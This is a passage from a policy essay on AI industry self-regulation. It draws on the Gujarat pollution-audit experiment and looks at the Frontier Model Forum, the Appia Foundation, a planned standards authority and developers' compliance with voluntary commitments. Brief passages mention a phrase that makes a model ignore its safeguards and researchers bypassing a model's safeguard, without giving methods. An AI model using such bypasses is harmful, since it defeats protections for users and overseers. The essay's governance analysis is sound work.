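Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make good use of companies' wish to behave properly but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

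Inspection seems to have helped more than explicit threats did, which complicates the theory of the shadow of hierarchy. But regulators presumably threaten the facilities they trust least, so the threatened facilities may have been worse for reasons the researchers could not observe.

If the results apply to AI, voluntary commitments will have the least effect on the developers that most need to change. Air pollution regulators could identify the equivalent companies from years of inspection records, but no comparable records exist yet for AI developers.

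### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Expulsion and inspection both depend on someone finding out the truth. If the Council's auditors report that everyone complies, the careless developer no longer risks expulsion, and joining becomes attractive again. The best evidence on how to get honest audits comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

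Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years, they could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban them for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an average audit, while a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

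The study covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed four things there:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements without warning the plants.
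- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

The engineers also checked some plants under the old system, which made it possible to measure how often ordinary auditors misreported. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of ordinary plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73 per cent of their readings fell just below it. When the engineers measured the same plants, 59 per cent were over the limit. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would satisfy the law without attracting attention.

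Across all pollutants, the engineers found about 44 of every 100 readings at ordinary plants over the limit, but auditors reported only 15 or 16, so about 29 in 100 were false reports of compliance. At plants under the new system, about 38 readings in 100 were over the limit and auditors reported 33. That left about 5 false reports in 100, roughly 80 per cent fewer than at ordinary plants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant where the researchers had assigned and paid it than at a plant that was its customer. Differences in auditors' ability therefore do not explain the improvement, since these firms could measure pollution honestly but chose not to when the plant was the customer.

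About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than ordinary plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For organic pollution in waste water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre; the average was 191 milligrams and the limit is 30. Water pollution accounted for most of the reduction, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty ordinary plants enlarged the difference, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings.

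The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the plants furthest above it. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the dirtiest plants a strong reason to clean up and the others little reason to do so.

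### What each change could have contributed

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each separately, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. We can still work out what each change could have done and why it might have failed alone.

| Change | How it could help | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A plant can't look for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one | An auditor on a very low fee may still invent readings |
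| Fixed pay from a central fund | The fee covers the work and doesn't depend on the result | An auditor could keep the money and skip the work |
| Repeat measurements | An auditor risks losing future work by lying | Plants that choose their auditors would still reward leniency |
| Bonus for accuracy | Honest work earns more | Nobody can calculate the bonus without repeat measurements |

There is some separate evidence about the bonus. The pollution auditors reported at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. At the same time, the researchers showed auditors how they scored accuracy by applying the formula to the first year's readings, and this feedback may have had its own effect.

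The evidence on repeat measurements is weaker. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked at an ordinary plant became more accurate at ordinary plants. This suggests they changed their behaviour once they realised somebody might check. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, because firms that worked under both systems had the extra money whichever plant they were visiting.

The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and engineers might eventually collude. The plants also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters that day and turn them off afterwards. About 30 per cent of plants under each system submitted no audit report in the first year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it.

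### What carries over to AI

Repeating an auditor's test to check the auditor's honesty should work well for AI. The engineers in Gujarat typically arrived ten days after the auditor, and a factory's emissions could have changed by then. An AI developer can store the exact version of a model that an auditor tested, so a second team can repeat the test on the same model with the same tools.

Two honest teams would still get somewhat different results. Suppose a model succeeds at 5 per cent of break-in attempts. In 200 runs it will succeed ten times on average, but results between about 4 and 16 are normal. If the auditor counts 9 successes and the second team counts 14, the difference could be due to chance, but if the second team counts 31, the auditor would need to explain it. Suspicious patterns can also appear without a second test, as they did in Gujarat. If an auditor's counts for many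 models were mostly 8, 9 or 10, and almost never 11 or 12, the obvious reason would be the limit of 10. But this pattern might take years to notice if developers release only a few major models a year.

Measuring whether audits make AI safer is much harder, because AI has no agreed equivalent of the toxic emissions used in the chemical studies. Those emissions harm people directly, and the government required nearly every large plant to report them. A model's score on a break-in test only indicates what criminals might do with it. Honest auditing could make the scores accurate, but it would not show that they measure the right thing.

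AI tests also change quickly. King and Lenox used only chemicals that stayed on the government's list throughout their study, so that a longer list wouldn't look like more pollution. An AI body could keep some tasks the same in every version of a test. But developers might train their models on those tasks, and eventually every model might pass them.

The small number of developers limits what researchers can learn. If six developers took part in an experiment like the one in Gujarat, with three under each system, there would be only 20 ways to divide them. Even if assigned auditors made no difference, the three developers that had them would all get more accurate audits than the other three one time in 20 by chance. Comparing members with non-members may be impossible, because in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to join a scheme at the same time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger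 gave this as a reason for studying chemicals instead. Researchers could assign auditors to individual models rather than developers, but several models from one company are not independent cases.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the study, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. If only three organisations could test an advanced AI model, random assignment would often send a developer the same auditor as last time, and the team repeating the test would belong to one of the auditor's two competitors. A government testing institute could repeat the tests without competing for the fees. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning how a client operates takes a lot of work, which is probably true of AI.

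The most transferable lesson is that a developer should not choose and pay its own auditor unless someone independent repeats part of the work. Gujarat's rules on auditors' qualifications, licences and rotation did not prevent false reports while plants controlled the auditors' income. An AI standards body could collect fees from its members and assign the auditors itself, which would stop each developer from shopping for a lenient one. But if developers also ran the body, they could still agree to approve only lenient auditors. The Gujarat experiment did not have this problem because the researchers assigned the auditors and owned no plants.

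It is less certain which parts of the package a body could leave out, and whether honest audits would change anything without a regulator. The plants that cut their pollution were those that risked losing their electricity. A voluntary body's closest equivalent is expulsion, and the evidence for it comes mainly from the comparison of four trade associations. Expulsion would also be awkward in a body with five members, because the body would lose a fifth of its membership and could no longer require audits of the developer that had just failed one.

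## The AI bodies' own documents: who governs, funds and can leave them

Auditors in Gujarat became more honest once someone other than the factories they audited chose and paid them. An industry-led AI standards body might one day choose auditors for developers, so it matters who chooses and pays the people who run the body. Two such bodies exist, the Frontier Model Forum and the Appia Foundation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a third, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but its launch had not been confirmed by early December 2026.

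### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and chambers of commerce. US law allows such associations to lobby, but the Forum's stated policy is not to.

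The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to an operating board made up of representatives of the member companies, whose fees fund the organisation. Each board member presumably answers to the company that employs them. The Forum has to make its annual tax return public, which shows how much money it receives and what it pays its senior staff, but not why a committee preferred one safety test to another.

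To join, a company needs a frontier model, which the Forum defines as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If the best of those older models scored 60 on the relevant tests, a developer whose model scored 65 would qualify, even if the best new model scored 90. The Forum deliberately made the definition broad to include more organisations that could contribute. But a developer whose model scored 55 would not qualify, however many customers it had.

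The founders' joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), also requires members to show a strong commitment to safety. That condition could exclude careless developers that only want the label, which would reduce the adverse selection that King and Lenox found in Responsible Care. But it is vague enough that it could also be used to exclude an unwelcome competitor, and the announcement doesn't specify who decides whether an applicant is committed enough.

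### What the Forum offered outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's founders intended to give outsiders some influence. They planned to consult governments and civil society about the Forum's design and to set up an advisory board within months. In an earlier description of itself, the Forum also promised a global advisory board with leaders from academia and civil society. The current description does not mention one.

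Under the Forum's current description, nobody outside the member companies has a place in its governance, though it may still consult outsiders informally. An advisory board could not have overruled the companies, but it could have raised objections while drafts were still easy to change.

The same revision changed one of the Forum's aims from advancing "independent research and science" to advancing "the science" of AI safety. This may be ordinary editing, but the Forum can drop a commitment to outsiders from its website without having to explain why, which puts it in a similar position to the invented Council when it raised its limit.

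The founders also planned secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could be very useful, because a phrase that makes one developer's model ignore its safeguards may also work on other companies' models. Publishing the phrase would help attackers, so there is a good reason to share it privately.

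Private sharing still leaves outsiders dependent on the members' honesty. A developer that has found a serious weakness may want to delay telling its competitors, and they may never learn that it knew. A duty to share can be enforced only if someone can inspect the developer's records. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy, argued in October 2026 that incident reporting "cannot be done through ad hoc arrangements", according to The Straits Times. He pointed to a proposed UN framework as one way to oversee such reporting.

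The Forum also publishes guidance, including technical reports issued in 2025 on how developers can assess dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. Developers can adopt the methods in these reports, and outsiders can compare a developer's practice with them, but the reports do not set pass-or-fail limits for models.

### The Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source software projects, launched Appia in June 2026. Its announcement, Linux Foundation (2026), lists 13 initial members. They include the AI model developers Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Most of the others, including Siemens, Ericsson and Mastercard, build AI into their products or services. Nemko tests and certifies products, and Armilla AI insures against AI failures.

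Appia's task is to turn general standards and laws into criteria that an assessor can check. Suppose a hospital buys scheduling software built on an OpenAI model. OpenAI would show that the model meets the criteria for models, and the software company would show that its additions meet those for applications. The hospital could then rely on both without testing everything again. Appia calls this "evidence pass-through". It should save a lot of work, but if OpenAI's evidence were wrong, the mistake would affect every company that relied on it.

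According to the Appia Foundation, members write these specifications in working groups that any member can join. Anyone can read the published specifications and use them for free, so a university group could check one and publish its objections.

Appia advises companies to join soon, because early members can influence the criteria "while they are still taking form". Nemko Digital made much the same argument when it announced its membership. The advice is sensible and agrees with what Büthe and Mattli found about early information in international standard-setting. But a patients' group that doesn't join may not see a specification until changing it has become expensive.

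Appia has steering, general and contributor members, and it invites newcomers to become general or contributor members. A steering committee will decide whether Appia develops its own certification schemes. The Joint Development Foundation, which hosts Appia, also hosts a project whose charter allows steering members to sit on the committee that approves new entrants, but allows general members only to join working groups. Each project has its own charter, so Appia's rules may differ.

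Supporters stress that the host is neutral. *Linux Foundation launches Appia to create common AI assessment framework* argues that any large vendor acting alone would probably have produced a framework that served itself, and that the Linux Foundation lets rivals cooperate without one of them controlling the result. This seems right, but preventing Google from dominating Microsoft doesn't help if all the vendors want the same lenient criterion.

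Appia's mix of members offers more protection than the host does, because some members have different interests and could check one another, as Benner and colleagues hoped. An insurer loses money if lenient criteria make dangerous systems look safe. A manufacturer that builds AI into factory equipment may want strict tests for the models it buys, though perhaps not for the equipment it sells. A certifier's preference is harder to predict, since elaborate criteria bring it more work but very strict ones might put customers off.

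None of the initial members represents the people whom AI systems make decisions about. Appia intends to form an advisory board to bring in academia, government and civil society. The Forum's founders had similar intentions in 2023.

Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, describes its work as building an "accountability layer". He seems to mean that companies will be able to show others that their systems meet the criteria. This doesn't settle whether Appia itself has to answer to anyone for bad criteria.

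### Two bodies with broader membership

The Forum's founding announcement also described two older organisations, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, as valuable "multi-stakeholder efforts". Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership in 2016 to discuss good practice with academics and campaigners. They promised companies and others equal representation on its board.

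Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Leaving could embarrass the companies, but Access Now could do it only once. One member's departure doesn't prove that the Partnership was useless, but it suggests that giving campaigners seats is not enough if companies can listen to them without changing what they do.

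MLCommons is best known for comparing the speed of AI hardware, and it now also publishes safety benchmarks. Before it releases speed results, the companies that submitted them can examine one another's entries and object. Chip makers have a strong motive to find mistakes in a competitor's results, because customers use the results to decide what to buy. An AI standards body could let developers check one another's safety test results in the same way. This would work less well if the developers cared more about keeping the test easy than about beating each other at it.

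### How the planned authority lost its government backing

The plan for a new authority followed a confrontation between the US government and Anthropic. In June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put two new Anthropic models under export controls a few days after their launch. Amazon researchers had bypassed a safeguard on one of them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, but it had to switch off both models worldwide and could not restore access for two weeks. According to TechCentral, a South African technology news site, Anthropic complained that there had been no rules, protocol or playbook for the negotiation.

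In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would make such decisions more predictable. It would test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The US government would back it, and the AI industry would pay for most of it. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

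Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, the government could require frontier models to pass them before sale in the United States. Unless the voluntary arrangement set a minimum review period, a developer could presumably share a model two days before release and still claim to have taken part.

The value of an independent majority depends on who appoints the experts and who can remove them. If the developers chose all six independent experts on an 11-member board, that majority might not be independent in practice. According to TechCentral, the board's composition was still unresolved.

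Funding could matter just as much. Hassabis wrote that the body would need "substantial" funding to attract talented staff and pay for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times. If three developers each paid a third of the budget, the body would lose a third of its income if it angered one of them enough to leave. American brokers cannot put the same pressure on FINRA because they have to belong to it. A voluntary body could reduce the problem by asking each founder to pay five years' fees in advance.

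The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly welcomed the proposal. Dario Amodei agreed with its direction but had argued in June for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, thought comparable international bodies had worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties. He also warned that a process limited to companies could give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". TechCentral added that the proposal gave no African government a voice, although the body's decisions would affect which models reached African markets.

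The White House considered creating a public–private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李, in a fuller account titled *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, cites public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. These explanations may both be true, since opposition from powerful companies can weaken officials' support for an order. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

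etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reported that the three companies had already been holding working-group meetings since July, and that Sam Altman believed the leading developers had to create a standards body even without US government support. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

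This was fairly close to Hassabis's proposal, which was for either a public–private partnership or an industry self-regulator, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. It is unclear whether the companies kept the majority-independent board he proposed, which would matter even more in a body without government backing.

### What the authority would do, and who might run it

The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and specify how developers should carry out promises they had already made. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or how it would share the work with the federal testing centre. Some members doubted that the centre had enough resources.

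The companies considered candidates to lead the authority including Arati Prabhakar, who had been President Biden's science adviser; Sriram Krishnan, who had advised President Trump on AI; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Krishnan had said there would be no AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which decides which medicines Americans can buy. Leaders like these would know how governments work and might make the authority more credible to politicians, but appointing one wouldn't oblige it to answer to the government.

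Two possible science advisers show how closely connected the specialists are. Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates developers' models. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the federal testing centre. Both have the knowledge to challenge a weak test, but they also resemble the members of Biersteker's policy networks. If the authority, the developers and the testing centre all consulted the same few people, their agreement would be weaker evidence that a test was good. 李 notes that the companies had not formally approached everyone on the list.

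An October report of the authority's formal launch gave no source and remains unconfirmed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sums up progress since Amodei's September proposals and mentions the White House accord and outside evaluators at Anthropic, but no new standards body. Axios's list of developments since September, reprinted by Ya Libnan, doesn't include one either. On 4 December Hassabis, who by then was chair of Google DeepMind and had given up running Google's AI work, said that deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026).

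The companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Unless the authority starts work before then, developers will choose auditors it has not certified. The authority may later find it awkward to reject an auditor that a founding member already employs.

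### What outsiders can find out

The table compares the two existing bodies' public descriptions of themselves with press reports about the planned authority. "Not stated" means the point isn't in these sources, though it may be in a charter or membership agreement.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Appia Foundation | Planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board | Member companies supply its members | Not stated; a steering committee takes some decisions | Not stated |
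| Who pays | Members, through fees | Not stated | Not stated; Hassabis expected industry to pay most |
| Who may join | Developers of frontier models with a commitment to safety | Organisations that build, use, assess or insure AI | Undecided |
| What it publishes | Guidance and technical reports | Free specifications, still in draft | Nothing yet |
| Complaints or appeals | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
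| Sanctions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Exit | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Government role | None in its governance; aims to share information | None in its governance; officials may join a planned advisory board | No oversight |

The rows on complaints, sanctions and exit are the emptiest, though these matter most once something goes wrong. A developer might still suffer informal consequences if, for instance, journalists reported that it had left the Forum after a failed test. But a hospital challenging a bad specification would not know where to complain or whether anyone had to reply.

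The omission of sanctions from these documents is more understandable for the Forum and Appia than for the planned authority. The Forum mainly publishes guidance and helps members share information, and a company can't really violate a technical report. Appia does not specify who will run certification schemes based on its specifications, and those schemes could have their own appeals processes. The authority would certify auditors, so it would need a way to withdraw certificates and a way for auditors to object.

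Members of voluntary bodies can presumably leave, but the terms of exit could make a large difference. If Arden, the developer whose model broke in 31 times, could resign from the Council the same afternoon, it would never have to explain itself. The Council could instead require a year's notice, during which Arden would still have to report failed tests and admit auditors. Such a contract would not need new legislation, but the founders would have to be willing to bind themselves.

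### The case for letting developers lead

Testing an AI model well takes detailed knowledge of how people use it. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in task in 5 per cent of attempts. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so an evaluator who allowed only one attempt would badly underestimate the danger. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues that assessors should disclose which system they tested, which tools it had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, and what resources were available. Developers learn which of these details matter because they run such tests constantly.

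Developers also control access to unreleased models and can act quickly. Hassabis wanted his proposed body to start work within months, because he thought AI as capable as humans was "probably only a few short years away". Large-scale tests need expensive computers, which developers already own.

These are good reasons for developers to supply staff, money, models and computers, but weaker reasons for them to control the decisions. Hassabis's own proposal would have used the industry's money and expertise while giving independent experts a majority on the board. A government could also require early access to models by law, though passing the law would take time.

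Dave Karpf (2026) thinks developers should not have this power at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere chief executive has an interest in rules that suit his own company. Amodei seems to accept at least part of this. In his November essay he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi called that line conclusive.

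If self-regulation is only a partial solution, a joint body might still be worth having while legislators work on a law. But legislators may then regard the problem as solved and stop working on it. Governments disagree about how much to rely on industry in the meantime. Two days before The Information's report, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of advanced AI. The Straits Times describes their declaration as a call for binding government control to replace corporate self-regulation. The White House, by contrast, had asked three companies to agree on standards first.

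### Cohere's charge of a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

A cartel in the ordinary sense is a group of competitors who agree to limit supply or fix prices. A shared rule that delayed dangerous models would limit supply, so it would partly resemble a cartel even if everyone's motives were good. Whether antitrust law would permit it is a separate question. Gomez's broader complaint is about rules that large developers write and smaller ones have to follow.

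Such rules could hurt smaller developers through the fixed costs that Sacks complained about. If a required set of tests cost $20 million per model, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on testing one model, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend 10 per cent.

The planned authority would also decide which models need evaluation. 李 reports that it would probably leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round but could apply its standards to them later if their models became capable enough. Those developers might then have to meet criteria they had no part in writing. Some people in the industry already fear that the authority will be a barrier to competitors.

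Hassabis's proposal includes some protections for smaller developers. An exemption for start-ups would reduce the burden on small companies, open-source developers would have representatives on the board, and independent experts could outvote the largest companies. But Cohere may be too big to count as a start-up and too small to have much influence. The protections also help only if the companies keep them in the final plan. It would also help if fees and testing costs rose with a developer's revenue.

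Gomez has commercial interests too, since lighter rules might help Cohere compete with larger companies. But in November 2026 Cohere signed a declaration with OpenAI, Anthropic, seven other companies and the governments of six countries, including Canada and France. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed. Enforcement is unclear, so signing may commit Cohere to little. Even so, it is consistent with Gomez's claim that he objects to who writes the rules rather than to having rules.

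### Hybrid, temporary or semi-privatised?

The Forum has little in common with a hybrid in Stone's sense. It aims to benefit the public, but so do many trade associations. No government has delegated a task to it, and it does not exercise public authority. It also isn't temporary, since it has existed for more than three years and has an executive director.

Appia is also private, but it could acquire some public authority fairly easily. Companies are supposed to use its specifications to show that they meet their obligations, including legal ones. Appia says that meeting a specification is a technical result, and that whether this is enough depends on the relevant legal framework. If a regulator accepted Appia's criteria as proof of compliance, Appia's members would in effect be writing part of the regulation.

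The authority that Hassabis proposed in July would have been a clearer hybrid, combining government backing with industry money, and it could eventually have decided which models Americans were allowed to buy. The version reported in September is more clearly private, but it looks harder to hold to account. A senator who disliked a decision could have questioned the officials who backed the July body, whereas no official would be responsible for the September one. At least in this case, making the organisation less hybrid removed a forum where it could be questioned instead of adding one.

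The White House told three companies to agree on standards first, much as the politicians in Stone's later work hand difficult problems to somebody else. It didn't lose control of an existing body, and Lutnick's export controls had shown in June that the government could still stop a model within days. But that power is poorly suited to finding out why a committee chose a particular test.

### Whether a second body is a reassembled network

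The new authority could resemble the reassembled networks that worried Stone. Three of the Forum's four founders are planning it. The two bodies' aims also overlap, since the Forum already supports the development of safety standards. A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that new bodies don't necessarily solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create them to respond to public concern.

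But the Forum has not closed, and its founders have not disowned its work. The authority would also do things the Forum doesn't, such as certifying auditors and perhaps testing models. A trade association whose board consists of its members' representatives is a poor place to put an independent certifier. Setting up a separate organisation is therefore reasonable, and looks more like ordinary institution-building than an attempt to avoid questions.

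The larger risk is probably that several bodies will each be responsible for only part of the problem. OpenAI alone lists eight standards efforts it takes part in besides Appia. Some deal with quite different matters, such as labelling AI-generated images, so they don't all compete. Even so, CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* calls the growing number of national and international proposals a "cacophony".

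A developer might learn of a dangerous weakness through the Forum, its auditor might miss it, and the product might still meet Appia's specifications. The Forum could then say that it only shares information, the authority that it only certifies auditors, and Appia that it only writes criteria. All three might be right, and a parliamentary committee could spend months finding out who should have acted. Papadopoulos described the same blame-shifting among levels of government.

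The founders could prevent much of this before the authority opens. They could publish an agreement specifying which body must act on a reported weakness, how quickly it must tell the others, and who is accountable if nobody acts. They could also let the authority see reports that members share through the Forum, so that a developer could not tell its competitors about a weakness while hiding it from its auditor.

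## What AI developers did with their joint commitments

Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the Appia Foundation has said publicly what it would do to a member that broke a rule. But some of their members have been making joint promises to governments since 2023, and their record gives some idea of how developers behave when breaking a promise has few consequences for them. The record has to be read with care, because a developer that publishes nothing about a promise may have broken it or kept it without saying so.

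### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following July. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance, and a breach carried no penalty beyond bad publicity.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the answers. Random answers would match about half the time, so the scores involve a fair amount of judgement.

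The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Average scores varied widely between commitments, but so did the chance that an outsider could tell whether a company had complied, and the researchers did not score that chance.

| Commitment | Average score | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | Yes, by examining them |
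| Report publicly on models | 64% | Yes, since the promise is to publish |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Partly, from published research |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Hardly, if companies share it privately |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses | 35% | Only if the company publishes the tests |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Partly, but the promise is vague |
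| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Yes, since a secret reward attracts nobody |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Hardly, since details could help thieves |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Wang and colleagues give two different average scores for the commitment to secure them, because Palantir gets full marks in their detailed table and none in their summary. Both averages are low, but this is weak evidence that companies broke their promises, because a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it.

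The scores for rewarding outsiders who report flaws in models and for public reporting are more damaging. Eight companies scored zero on rewards, although a company that wants such reports has every reason to advertise that it rewards them. Only five of the 16 companies had published safety evaluations of their main model, which is about as close as the study comes to showing a breach. Even then, some companies did not have to report because they had not built a model that the commitments covered. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best of 2023 or, for companies that joined in September, more powerful than the company's own best model.

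High scores can mislead too. Many companies got full credit on the four indicators for marking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Those indicators are worth 13 percentage points, so a company could get the equivalent of a quarter of the average score without marking any audio or images.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum were the six highest scorers, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. This looks like the opposite of the adverse selection in Responsible Care, where the dirtier companies were more likely to join. Some of the gap is circular, because the researchers gave a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and the Forum counted. But that indicator explains at most about 3 of the 34 percentage points. A bigger problem is that the Forum's members are the large model developers for which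 the commitments were written, while companies such as Salesforce and Palantir mostly do other things. The comparison can't show whether the Forum made its members publish more or consists of companies that already did.

It is also unclear whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would presumably have done that anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making each promise, companies report what they did about it and whether they would have done the same without the promise.

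### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to twenty. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would manage severe risks. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the frameworks were due before the Paris summit of February 2025. The strictest clause, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), commits signatories "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds, which each company sets for itself.

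Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. After the deadline, the watchdog group the Midas Project graded the sixteen original signatories. None scored above a B-, and six got an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. In late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories still had not published a framework.

The newest assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of the nine had signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those had published a framework. Mistral, from France, and Z.ai, from China, had not, though the deadline had passed sixteen months earlier. Both clearly broke their promises, and outsiders could establish this without access to the companies' laboratories.

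Breaking the promise seems to have lowered Z.ai's score very little. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale that runs up to 4.3. Z.ai, which signed but didn't publish, got 0.88, almost the same as the 0.87 given to Alibaba Cloud, which never signed. Anthropic got the highest score, 2.66 (a C+), and Mistral got the lowest, 0.33.

Whether developers follow their frameworks is much harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute's index describes Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", but it bases this on Anthropic's own answer to a survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The five companies that answered the survey also had the five highest overall scores. Perhaps safer companies are more willing to answer, or perhaps answering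 helped their scores, since responding is itself one of the indicators. The institute also gives credit for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence until it is safe, so a low grade may partly reflect a disagreement about policy.

### Promises too vague to break

A company can publish a framework on time but commit to almost nothing in it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent.

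The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, describe their benchmark as aspirational, and older industries had decades to develop these practices. But a company that combined the best parts of its rivals' frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, so most could do much better without inventing new practices. SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

Some of the weakest areas matter directly for accountability. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Seven had no provision for internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. If Arden, the invented developer with the failed break-in test, had promised only to consider delaying its model, it could consider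 a delay, release the model the next morning, and still have kept its promise.

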